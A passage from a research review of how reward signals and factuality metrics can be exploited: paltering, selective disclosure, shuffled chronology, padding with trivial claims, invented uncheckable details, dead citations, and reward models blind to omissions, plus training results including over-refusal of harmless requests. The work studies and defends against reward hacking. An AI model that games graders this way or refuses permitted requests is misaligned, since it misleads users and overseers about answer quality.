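In the condition with three balls out of ten, which most resembles the ten-tests example, excess optimism was about the same as with no selection, and the correlation with the truth was no lower. With four kinds of ball, the best three of ten still differed a good deal between the urns. Selection hurt receivers most when there were so many balls that almost any sender could show three good ones. A policy that answers from a large literature is probably closer to that case.

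A minority of senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but avoided doing so when it was yellow, apparently because they did not want to deceive. When senders chose three balls out of 50 to show, this group made up 17% of them and earned an average of 51 points a round, compared with 65 for those who always showed their best. Reinforcement learning shifts a policy toward whatever earns more reward, so a trained policy may show less of this restraint than people do.

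Receivers in this experiment also had advantages that raters of AI answers usually lack. They knew how many balls the sender had drawn and what the sender wanted, and after each round they saw all the balls.

### Paltering between people

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 184 executives on a negotiation course about how often they misled others. The share who said they did so in some or most of their negotiations was 52% for paltering (misleading with true statements), 57% for leaving a false belief uncorrected and 21% for lying outright.

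These survey figures warrant some caution. One of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, was later accused of data fraud in other work, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where her co-authors recorded who had handled the data, three of the four state that she helped collect the data for this survey but not for the paper's other studies. The fourth didn't know. Rogers has posted the survey data online.

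The experiments are more relevant to ratings. In one, 80 students played landowners selling a property that would be worth far more if the buyer developed it commercially. The buyer, who worked for the experimenters, planned to do so. When a seller asked about the plan, the buyer admitted it, lied, or replied, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

| Buyer's reply | Sellers who expected commercial use | Average lowest price sellers would accept |
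|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The palter lowered the price about 85% as much as the lie did. Before the sellers learned the truth, they trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally. Afterwards, their trust fell by 1.9 points on a seven-point scale for buyers who had paltered and by 2.2 for those who had lied. Raters of AI answers are usually in the same position as the sellers before the truth came out, when the sellers did not rate deceptive buyers as less trustworthy.

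People who palter judge it more kindly than their targets do. In another experiment, pairs negotiated by online chat. Buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers, once they knew the facts, rated it at 2.8. Rogers and colleagues suggest that palterers focus on whether their statements were true, while targets focus on the false impression. Factual precision measures only whether statements are true, so its score would be closer to the palterer's rating than to the target's.

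Instructions to be honest may not help much either. Of the buyers told to answer directly and without lying, 20% paltered anyway. Language models palter too, and Liang and colleagues found that training for human approval makes them do it more.

### Ratings that account for what is missing

One response is to require more claims. Farina and colleagues considered requiring senders to use all the room they have, but concluded that this would do little against selection because senders with plenty to choose from already use it all. The recall term in VeriScore resembles such a rule, since any supported claim counts toward it.

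Letting the speaker present more evidence helps more. In their theory, a listener who can take in the evidence is always better informed by seeing a larger share of it. For raters with limited attention, a developer could ask for a summary such as "eight of ten tests were favorable", and a claim checker that could find all the tests could check the count.

A developer could also fix the topics in advance, for example by requiring every answer about a supplement to compare it with a placebo and cover drug interactions. This leaves the policy less to choose from, but the list may omit important facts. In the urn experiment, where senders could show three balls, an ideal receiver could have achieved a correlation of 0.82 when senders chose from ten balls and 0.73 when they had only three.

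The most direct approach is to tell raters what the answer could have included. Before seeing the answer, an expert or a separate model lists the relevant findings. Raters then mark any omission that would change a reader's decision. The reward model would also need the list, because it could not learn from the answers alone that 60% of the people given a placebo in this particular trial also slept better. It might learn only general patterns, such as that advice on supplements should mention interactions.

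Asking raters what is missing takes less work. It may make them more suspicious, but it doesn't tell them which facts exist. The results from Jin and colleagues suggest adding feedback, such as regularly showing raters what the answers they approved had left out. Developers could also collect a second rating after revealing the omitted facts, since the sellers in the land experiment marked palterers down once they learned what had been omitted.

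Comparing two answers side by side gives a rater some protection against omissions without extra work, because one answer may mention what the other leaves out. That protection will probably weaken during training. If the policy learns to leave out the same inconvenient fact every time, neither answer will reveal it.

### What the rater would have to know

All of this depends on knowing roughly what evidence exists. Suppose the rater in the ten-tests example thinks it equally likely that laboratories ran three tests or ten, and that the number of tests has nothing to do with the product's quality. The correct probability after three favorable results is 63%. If the laboratories ran ten tests, even this careful rater's estimate is eight percentage points too high. Outside such examples, there is often no agreed list of relevant facts, and the policy may have access to evidence that neither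 the rater nor the person who made a list has found.

The rater also has to know which way the selection is biased. This is obvious with a seller, who wants a high price, but less obvious with a policy trained on ratings. The policy is rewarded for approval, so it may choose facts that favor whatever the user already hopes is true. Raters can still be wary of evidence for the answer's conclusion, though they may find this hard when they agree with that conclusion.

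Too much suspicion can also do harm. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi model a court in which one party can try to persuade the judge that the other has withheld evidence. They find that without suitable safeguards, such questioning makes the court's decisions worse. Similarly, raters who treat every gap as concealment would punish answers that leave something out because the policy lacks the information. The policy could then learn to fill those gaps with plausible details that nobody can check. Even an answer that covers everything on a good list can mislead by the order in which it presents the facts.

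## Tests on fixed texts: what rewriting and claim checking let through

The order of facts is fairly easy to test, because a researcher can rearrange a true account and see whether a filter detects the change. In tests of this kind, researchers don't train a model against the filter. They write or collect misleading texts, run them through a claim checker, a rewriter or a reward model, and compare the results with those for honest texts.

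### True events in a false order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built the MontageLie benchmark from 1,303 source texts, about half TV episode transcripts and half book passages. Each comes with an accurate summary. To turn a summary into a lie, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, splits it into events in chronological order, and a program shuffles them. The model then writes a new story one event at a time, with instructions that each event happens after those already told. In the paper's example, Mike is violent, Amy leaves him, and she later goes out with John. The shuffled version puts the outing first, so Amy seems to have provoked the violence.

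The four difficulty levels differ in the share of event pairs in the wrong order, which is 80–90% for easy lies, 55–65% for medium, 30–40% for hard and 5–15% for extreme. A story with ten events has 45 pairs, so an extreme lie reverses only three to six of them. Annotators checked 200 of the lies and found that nearly all changed the meaning of the summary but left the events themselves intact.

The results are AUC scores, which give the percent chance that a method rates a randomly chosen true summary above a randomly chosen lie. Guessing would score 50.

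| Method | Unit it judges | Easy | Extreme | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Single claims | 50.85 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| AlignScore | Single sentences | 56.51 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| Qwen3 32B | Whole text | 65.80 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | Whole text | 68.77 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore | Claims and their order | 69.06 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FActScore also used GPT-4o mini here, so the same model scored almost 14 points higher when it read the whole text than when it checked the claims separately. A stronger verifier would not fix FActScore, because if every claim is true and none mentions the order of events, even a perfect verifier gives the misleading text and the truthful one the same perfect score. Whole-text judges should improve as models do, and the ones tested date from 2024 and 2025, so current models could probably score well above 64.

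DoveScore is the repair that Zheng and colleagues propose. It separates claims about events from descriptive claims, such as "octopuses have three hearts", and checks both kinds against the source. It then sorts the supported events twice, once by their order in the source and once by their order in the text under test. The score is

a · E · O + (1 − a) · D,

where a is the share of claims that describe events, E and D are the supported shares of event claims and descriptive claims, and O is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order.

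Suppose eight of a story's ten claims describe events and all ten are true. The honest version scores 1. An easy lie with 85% of its pairs reversed scores 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.32, and an extreme lie with 10% reversed scores 0.92. If DoveScore worked as designed, it would therefore catch almost every easy lie. It reached only 69, so the model must often have failed at one of the steps, and Zheng and colleagues identify sorting as the step that most needs work. DoveScore scores 14.8 points higher than FActScore but only one point higher than the same model does when asked to judge the whole text.

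Even with perfect sorting, DoveScore would catch only false chronology. The Noctavel answer misleads by mentioning magnesium right after the trial result, but claims about magnesium are descriptive, so DoveScore doesn't penalize where they appear. Neutral rewriting doesn't help with either problem. Priest's rewriter puts complaints into chronological order, but a rewriter that sees only the answer has to take the chronology from it.

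### True claims about different people

A text can also be misleading when every claim in it is true, because the claims may be about different people. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share. They gave language models five Wikipedia passages retrieved for each name and asked for a biography. One model, Llama 2 13B, wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year is that of a swimmer, and the death year is that of a man from American football. The biography gets a FActScore of 100% because Wikipedia supports every claim in it.

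Chiang and Lee's corrected score, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that an uninformed reader would take to be about one person. It then matches each group to a Wikipedia page and checks its claims against that page alone. Annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |
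| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |

The correction reverses the order of the two smaller models. These models had not been asked to mislead anyone, and Llama did well on FActScore because it tended to copy sentences from the passages, which keeps each claim supported no matter whom it is about.

An automatic version of D-FActScore found only about half of Llama's gap between the two scores. The repair also deals only with mistaken identity. Chiang and Lee mention a case it doesn't cover, a sentence stating that Tokyo has about 14 million people *because* Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the "because" is false, and an extractor that lists the two facts drops that false link.

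### Padding an answer with safe claims

A false chronology or a mixed-up biography can score as well as an honest text, and a padded text can score better. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, describe two ways to pad a text. A model can make trivial claims that hold for almost anyone, such as "Biden is a human", or repeat one safe claim in different words. They wrote a few biographies by hand in each style, had a model produce more, and fine-tuned Mistral 7B and GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, to imitate the results.

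Their repair, Core, works between the extraction of claims and their verification. It starts from a list of bland statements that are true of anyone in the domain, such as "this is a person" or "this person exists". Each extracted claim gets a weight for how much it adds to them:

w(claim) = −log P(claim | bland statements).

Core then picks the set of claims with the largest total weight in which no claim follows from another, and sends only that set to the verifier. If a biography states that Michael Collins was the command module pilot of Apollo 11 and also that he was a pilot, Core counts only one of the two claims. Core also leaves out claims that follow from the bland statements.

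| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial claims | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial claims | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated claims | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without Core, GPT-2 beat the normal Mistral biographies by 28 points with text that contained almost no information. Repetition didn't work for GPT-2, presumably because a model has to produce a true claim about a person before it can repeat it.

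Suppose a biography has 30 claims, 54% of them supported. Raising that share to 83% would take 51 trivial claims if they were added to the text, but only 19 if they replaced existing claims at random. This suggests that under a length limit, a policy trained on factual precision would tend to write less informative answers.

Core lowers scores for normal biographies only slightly, but it lowered SAFE's score for normal medical answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. It also doesn't check whether a claim matters to the reader. Core would probably keep the claim that Noctavel contains magnesium, because it is neither trivial nor a repeat, and the text would still lack the warning about blood thinners.

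Adding phrases with no factual content to a summary can raise its score on some automatic checkers. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, studied methods that score a summary against its source document. When they appended the sentence "The summary entails the information the document discusses" to a claim about the release of the PlayStation 4, AlignScore's rating rose from 0.33 to 0.76. For several specialized checkers, phrases like this raised scores by 0.10 to 0.15 on average, about as much as correcting real errors did.

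The phrases hardly changed GPT-4o mini's scores when it was prompted to score the summaries directly. But it relied partly on its own knowledge. When the source document contradicted well-known facts, it rated an unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the document was accurate.

### What an uncheckable claim earns

Trivial claims are safe because anyone can verify them. An invented detail that nobody can verify is riskier, and whether it raises the score depends on the scoring rule. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, and the evidence supports six but the verifier can't settle the other four.

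| Credit for an uncheckable claim | Score of this answer | Swapping a doubtful claim for an uncheckable one pays if the doubtful claim's chance of support is below |
|---|---|---|
| None, as if false | 0.60 | Never pays |
| A quarter | 0.70 | 25% |
| Half | 0.80 | 50% |
| Left out of the count | 1.00 | The precision of the rest of the answer |

The last column matters most for training. Suppose a policy assigns only a 40% probability to a date that the verifier can look up. If uncheckable claims earn half credit, the policy scores higher on average by replacing the date with a claim nobody can look up. If the rule leaves uncheckable claims out of the count, the policy can add any number of them without lowering its score.

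The main metrics give no credit for claims without supporting evidence. FActScore counts only the claims that its source supports. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) describes how VeriScore sorts the claims it extracts into supported and unsupported, so a claim without evidence counts as unsupported. SAFE is one of a family of metrics that, according to Jiang and colleagues, give each claim a yes-or-no label, which leaves no separate category for claims that nobody can settle.

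VeriScore makes an exception for claims it doesn't extract, such as opinions, which it leaves out of the count. Wording alone can determine whether a claim is left out. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model judge whether a claim is verifiable without looking for evidence, partly by whether the claim is specific. A claim that nurses at a named hospital recommend Noctavel would pass this test, then lower the score when the search found nothing. "People swear by it" would probably fail the test and so not lower the score. A policy trained under this combination might replace invented details with vague praise.

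Other systems are more lenient. Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, label claims as supported, unsupported or undecidable and compute a penalty,

H = (U + 0.5 · N) / √V,

where U is the number of unsupported claims, N the number of undecidable ones and V the number of all claims that went to the verifier. The answer in the example gets 2/√10 ≈ 0.63. It would get 1.26 if the four claims were false and 0 without them. The half weight is a compromise, because an undecidable claim may be accurate but poorly documented, or it may be a plausible combination of real facts that nobody can confirm.

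*Nomad* (2026) presents a system that explores a topic and writes a report with citations. It gives a quarter of the credit to uncheckable claims, meaning those for which the checker can't retrieve any of the cited pages. A claim gets no credit if the checker retrieves a page that doesn't support it. Because a dead link earns more than a live link to the wrong page, a policy trained on this score could learn to cite pages that don't load.

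The most lenient rule is in a labeling prompt in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026). It counts a claim as a hallucination only if the claim contradicts the reference answer or itself, or gets a specific, verifiable detail wrong. Correct information that is missing from the reference therefore passes, but so would the claim about the Lyon nurses, unless the person or model applying the label happened to know that they don't exist.

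A separate label for unsettled claims at least lets a developer decide later how to score them. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) marks such claims "not enough information". When one annotator finds evidence for or against a claim and another finds none, the annotator with evidence prevails. So whether a claim gets this label depends partly on how hard the annotators search. Giving unsettled claims no credit is the safest rule against invented claims, but it penalizes true claims when a search misses the evidence.

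### What a rewrite changes besides style

Style-normalized rewriting depends on a model that can change one property of a text and leave the rest alone. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to do this with properties such as sentiment, and it tended to correct the spelling as well. One film review full of typos had a reward score of −7.6. The score rose to −5.6 when GPT-4o rewrote the review so that it no longer began with a vowel, and it stayed at −5.6 when GPT-4o put the vowel back. Under the usual formula for converting reward scores to preferences, a two-point lead corresponds to an 88% chance of being preferred.

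The same thing happened with ordinary chatbot answers. The rewards for a large set of them shifted noticeably after two rewrites that should have canceled out, one reversing the sentiment and the other restoring it.

RATE corrects for this by comparing a text that GPT-4o has rewritten once with one that it has rewritten twice. Both rewrites include the same accidental clean-up, so the remaining difference comes from the intended change. To test the method, the team added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter itself should not affect the reward. Comparing originals with single rewrites suggested an effect that grew as the typos increased, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. The method assumes that the clean-up is the same in both directions and that its effect on the reward adds to the effect of everything else.

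Raters who compare two neutral rewrites get some of the same protection, since changes the rewriter makes to both answers cancel out. Changes to only one answer still affect the comparison. Correcting its typos is harmless and arguably the purpose of rewriting. But if the rewriter also clarifies a confused explanation or hides a gap in the reasoning, raters lose evidence that the original answer was worse.

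RATE also matters to developers who subtract the effect of style from a reward. Several reward models appeared to favor long answers strongly in a simple comparison of long and short ones, but much less under RATE. A developer who relied on the simple comparison would subtract too much.

Automatic judges have been tested on whether their verdicts stay the same when only the wording changes, and the results are mixed. Zheng and colleagues also reworded every text in MontageLie, for example by telling the same events through flashbacks, and the distribution of GPT-4o mini's scores stayed much the same. This is reassuring, but individual verdicts could still have changed without altering the distribution much.

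Ramprasad and Wallace found that several specialized checkers reacted to harmless rewording, and some reacted more strongly to it than to the correction of a factual error. Two checkers often gave lower scores when a sentence such as "the author mistakenly believed their test was on a certain day" became "the author did not realize their test was not on the day they thought". Users would seldom find out about such failures. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, point out that automated fact-checkers generally don't record whether a reworded claim would have received the same verdict.

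None of these studies ran a direct test of ratings by people. Such a test would have one group choose between two answers and another group choose between neutral rewrites of the same two. Where the groups disagreed, experts could then decide whether the choice based on the rewrites was better.

### Flaws in answers that look alike

Another approach is to start with answers that already look the same. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, built RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs of one good and one flawed answer. For 784 of the pairs, on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys drafted or revised the questions and the good answers. GPT-5 mini introduced one specific flaw into each answer while keeping its length, structure and register, and law students reviewed the results. These flawed answers are on average 1% longer than the good ones. The other 419 pairs come from an older general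 benchmark, and the paper gives no length comparison for them.

The team tested eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on 967 of the pairs. Overall, the models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy varied widely by type of flaw. The table shows the simple average accuracy of the eight models for six of the thirteen types.

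| Flaw | Average preference for the good answer | Worst model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses which side has to prove its case | 97% | 87% | 100% |
| Bends the reasoning toward what the user wants | 84% | 51% | 99% |
| Cites invented court cases | 77% | 34% | 98% |
| Adds citations that don't support the point | 71% | 46% | 96% |
| Leaves out one element of a legal test | 62% | 46% | 79% |
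| Removes hedges such as "likely" | 60% | 21% | 77% |

The contrast between the first row and the fifth matters most for content-level persuasion. Both flaws leave the answer's conclusion and general structure intact. The reward models nearly always detected a reversed burden of proof, but they did only slightly better than chance when the answer omitted a required element. Larger models were not always better at detecting omissions, as the 20-billion-parameter model scored 61% and one with 3 billion scored 79%. Each type of flaw has only about 70 test pairs, so a single model's score of 60% could be off by 11 or 12 points, and larger proprietary reward models may do better.

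A reward model that can't look anything up can't verify that a cited case exists. One flawed answer about a tenant's rights cites an invented case, *Garcia v. Evergreen Props.*, with a volume, page, court and year. Some models almost always rejected answers with such citations, while the weakest preferred them about two times in three.

One model preferred the flawed answer, the one without hedges, in almost four out of five pairs. A rewriter that deletes hedges, as the prompts in *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* tell it to, would make the good answer in such a pair the same as the flawed one, so raters could not tell which was better.

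Liu and colleagues also tried to repair the reward models, and one experiment suggests that removing style achieves little here. A reward model of this type computes its score as a weighted sum of internal features. The team looked at pairs that had fooled a model, estimated which combination of features separated the flawed answers from the good ones, and removed that combination from the weights. On the types of flaw that each model handled worst, this raised the preference for good answers by 16.7 points on average. Removing only a combination that stood for style lowered it by 0.8 points, but the measure of style was rough because the team derived it by comparing long good answers with short ones.

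### When training would exploit a gap

A gap in a filter doesn't show that a policy will learn to exploit it, and Liu and colleagues did not use their reward models to train a policy. For training to favor a flawed answer over an honest one, the flawed answer has to score higher, because under the usual objective with a KL penalty, two answers with the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the starting model. FActScore gives MontageLie's false stories about the same scores as the true ones, so training on FActScore alone would not push a policy toward them. But if the reward also includes raters' approval, and raters prefer the false story, the claim check will not counteract that preference.

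Padding is more dangerous because it raises the score by itself. Jiang and colleagues note that researchers already train models against FActScore. If a padded biography scores 0.83, a normal one scores 0.54, and the KL penalty β is 0.05, then at the optimum, training multiplies the padded biography's probability relative to the normal one's by exp(0.29/0.05), or about 330. Training against a reward model that prefers answers without hedges similarly makes those answers more likely.

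Reinforcement learning can also reinforce a flawed answer only if the policy sometimes produces it. Chiang and Lee's models mixed up people with the same name even though nothing encouraged it, so a similar policy would produce that flaw early in training. A skillfully misleading chronology is probably much rarer. But if the starting model produces one in every 10,000 answers, a run that samples 100,000 answers will include about ten.

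Fixed tests can also make a filter look safer than it is, because they contain only the flaws someone thought to include. A policy trained hard against the filter may learn to produce others.

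## Removing style features in practice: training penalties and a leaderboard adjustment

No run has trained a policy on human ratings of rewritten answers. The closest evidence comes from experiments that remove one style feature, usually length, from the reward and then train a policy on the remaining reward. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, makes a similar correction to human votes but does not train a model on the result.

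### A length penalty and its side effects

To see whether optimization pressure moves in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to each prompt, here four. A public reward model from the Skywork series supplied the score r, and the team subtracted a charge for length:

training reward = r − λ · (number of tokens)/100.

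Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. The team set λ to 0, 4 or 8, trained four policies at each value from different random seeds, and stopped each run after 600 steps.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
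| Chance that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Right answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

TriviaQA consists of short factual questions that the model answers in its own words, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam. Stated confidence is the probability the model gives that its TriviaQA answer is right. The last row reports sycophancy, which did not change significantly.

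The penalty shortened answers as intended. At λ = 8 it also made the policy more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA, while MMLU accuracy held steady. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the harm, not reinforcement learning itself. This is harmful bias substitution in Lamparth and colleagues' taxonomy.

Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, and falling accuracy accounts for 15 of those 19 extra points. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models tend to score answers without hedges higher. That could explain the rise in confidence, but it does not obviously explain why the policy got more questions wrong. They did not test whether the reward model scored confident answers higher in these runs, or count how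 often the policies declined to answer.

The size of the penalty matters too. Without a penalty, training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, so there was little length bias to remove. Setting λ to 4 returned answers to about their original length, roughly as a good correction should, and the four-point loss of accuracy was within the margin of error. Accuracy clearly fell only at λ = 8, which made answers much shorter than they were originally. Even then, the runs varied widely, with a 95% interval for average accuracy of 0.29 to 0.52. Style-normalized rewriting would not reward brevity as this length penalty does.

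Expressed confidence is a presentation feature, so the experiment shows pressure moving from one such feature to another rather than to content. A rewriter that evened out both length and expressions of certainty would have prevented this particular shift.

Nobody checked whether the policies also left out more inconvenient facts or invented more details. Lamparth and colleagues cite a separate audit of the same reward model that gave some reason to check. The audit used pairs of answers of equal length that differed in one attribute. For 10 of the 17 attributes tested, the reward model preferred answers with the attribute, while a stronger language model preferred answers without it. Those 10 included invented supporting details and a made-up quotation attributed to a named official. Because the paired answers were equally long, a length correction would not remove these rewards.

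An earlier re-evaluation by Miao and colleagues, also discussed by Lamparth and colleagues, applied the same kind of penalty to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a different reward model. GPT-4's ratings of quality still declined late in training, and the models had begun to refuse too many requests. Miao and colleagues gave examples of these refusals but did not compare their number with that of an unpenalized run. If the pattern is real, the same penalty can have different side effects in different models, so developers would find it hard to list in advance which features to watch.

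### Two published corrections, retested

A fixed penalty is crude, and researchers have published more careful corrections. Lamparth and colleagues retested two of them with best-of-n sampling. The curve correction, by Huang and colleagues, plots reward against length for a large set of answers, fits a smooth curve and subtracts it from the reward. The probe correction, by Fein and colleagues, finds the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates long answers from short ones and removes it. Fein is also an author of the retest.

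A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each of five reward models selected the answer it scored highest, both before and after correction. Selecting the best of 64 corresponds to about 3.2 nats of KL divergence, which is moderate optimization pressure.

The curve correction worked by its own measure, reducing the average size of the correlation between reward and length across all answers from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. A likely reason is that some prompts call for longer answers than others, so a curve fitted to all prompts together can be wrong for any single prompt.

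The table shows the correlation within prompts on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. It also shows how often an automatic judge, adjusted for length, preferred the answer the reward model picked after correction to the one it picked before correction.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After curve correction | After probe correction | Win rate, curve | Win rate, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
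| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The probe correction brought the correlation closer to zero in every case and improved the choices of four reward models. The curve correction turned a mild preference for long answers into a preference for short ones in all three Skywork models, and its effect on quality was mixed. The Allen Institute's model did worse with both corrections. It already slightly favored shorter answers, so it may have had no harmful length bias to correct. On school mathematics problems, the curve correction cut the accuracy of the answers the model picked from 71.5%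 to 67.9%.

These results show that a correction can pass its own check and still make selection worse. The losses could come from substitution or overcorrection, but we can't tell which because nobody measured the confidence or content of the selected answers.

The wider literature has the same gap. Of the 30 works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed, five, including the two retested here, show quality falling in at least one setting. Twelve others report that the trained or selected policy improved but give too little information about what happened to other features. The remaining thirteen do not isolate the correction's effect on a policy. None of the 30 measured expressed confidence, omissions or invented facts in a policy's answers.

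In one surveyed project, researchers reweighted a reward model's training examples to make the model rely less on style. As a side effect, its accuracy on one set of easy safety tests fell by 44 points. The researchers traced the drop to examples in which a long, helpful answer was preferred to a short refusal. With less weight on those examples, the model apparently began to favor refusing harmless requests.

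### Corrections that kept or improved quality

Removing a style feature does not always do harm. ODIN, a 2024 method, gives the reward model two outputs, one trained to track length and the other trained to be uncorrelated with it. The developer discards the first after training. According to Lamparth and colleagues, policies trained on the remaining output scored better than policies trained on an ordinary reward model when answers were equally long.

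Two later attempts to reproduce ODIN were less successful. One found no advantage over ordinary training, but it compared policies after the same number of steps rather than at the same answer length. In the other, the ODIN policy scored below the model it started from, so the training may simply have failed.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent support. Its method, DIR, adds a small classifier trained to predict which of two answers is longer from the reward model's internal state. The reward model learns to predict human preferences while making the classifier's task as hard as possible. Unlike a simple correlation, the classifier can also detect nonlinear links between length and reward.

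The team trained two starting models with reinforcement learning on 20,000 prompts and tested them on nine benchmarks. The table compares DIR with an uncorrected public reward model and with a fixed length penalty.

| Reward | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, average | TriviaQA | OpenRLHF Llama 3 8B, average | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected Skywork | 63.3% | 49.0% | 56.9% | 52.9% |
| Fixed length penalty | 61.4% | 47.2% | 56.5% | 48.3% |
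| DIR | 66.2% | 55.9% | 59.3% | 52.5% |

DIR raised the average for both models. On a separate set of difficult requests, the Llama 3.1 policy's answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the baseline. The fixed penalty lowered TriviaQA accuracy for both models, as in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, but by 2 to 5 points instead of 15. It was also far weaker, subtracting 0.001 points per token, whereas λ = 8 subtracts 0.08. Reward scales differ between models, so this 80-fold difference is only a rough guide, but the comparison suggests that heavy penalties cause most of the harm.

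DIR is also a mild correction. On one test set, the correlation between reward and length was 0.53 for a standard reward model and 0.47 for DIR. Most of the association remained, which may partly explain why quality held up. The result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a feature is removed completely, as a neutral rewrite tries to do.

In a test on formatting, DIR came closer to removing the preference completely. Li and colleagues added a few misleading examples to a reward model's training data, falsely marking bold text as better in 0.7% of pairs and lists as better in 1.4%. A standard reward model trained on this data preferred the bold version of an answer 89% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time. With DIR, these figures were 51% and 52%. Accuracy rose on three of the four parts of a standard benchmark and fell from 98.3% to 93.0% on the other. The test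 shows that a reward model's preference for formatting can be removed almost completely, but not how a policy trained on that model would behave, because the team did not train one.

Better benchmark scores are good evidence against a general loss of ability but weak evidence about persuasion, because most of these benchmarks use answer keys, so persuasive wording can't earn credit for a wrong answer. A policy could improve at school mathematics and still learn to leave out drug interactions when it gives advice. Lamparth and colleagues therefore leave DIR unclassified in their survey.

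### When a stronger correction reverses the drift

*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) shows how sensitive training can be to the strength of a correction. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems, using rewards from a critic, a network that had learned to predict whether a solution is correct. The critic gave lower scores to longer solutions, even among those that were equally right or wrong, so the team took points from short solutions and gave points to long ones.

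They compared four strengths of correction, defined by how much the correction varies among solutions to the same problem, as a share of the score gap between right and wrong solutions. They measured accuracy on AIME 2026, a mathematics contest on which the starting policy scored 21.2%.

| Strength of correction | Change in solution length | Best accuracy during training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
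| 0% | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | −4% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | +13% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

The policy learned to write less without correction and more with the strongest correction. By linear interpolation, length would have stayed constant at a correction strength of about 20%, but a developer could not have found that value from the critic's scores on a fixed set of solutions. The comparison is rough because the runs lasted between 87 and 257 steps and the contest has only 30 problems.

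The strongest correction also gave the best result before the collapse, peaking at 29.2% accuracy, compared with 25.0% for a policy trained on true correctness labels. A developer who tested only at that point would have called the correction a success. As accuracy then fell, the policy went from stating its final answer about 2 times per solution to 68 times. This repetition tracked the loss of accuracy more closely than length did, but a developer correcting for length would not normally count it.

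Li and colleagues stopped the drift by turning the corrected score into a pass or a fail. Once a solution passed, a higher score brought no extra reward, and in three runs of more than 300 steps the average length stayed within 13% of its starting value. This might be useful for ratings in general, because if raters only approve or reject answers, polishing an answer that already passes doesn't increase the reward.

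Even with a pass mark, the policies got more wrong solutions approved as training continued, although the length of the solutions hardly changed. At the start of these runs, the share of solutions that passed was 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. By step 300, the difference was 4.5 to 5.4 points. None of the other style experiments measures false approval this directly, but the judge here was a neural network scoring mathematics, and human raters may make different mistakes.

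### How Chatbot Arena adjusts for style

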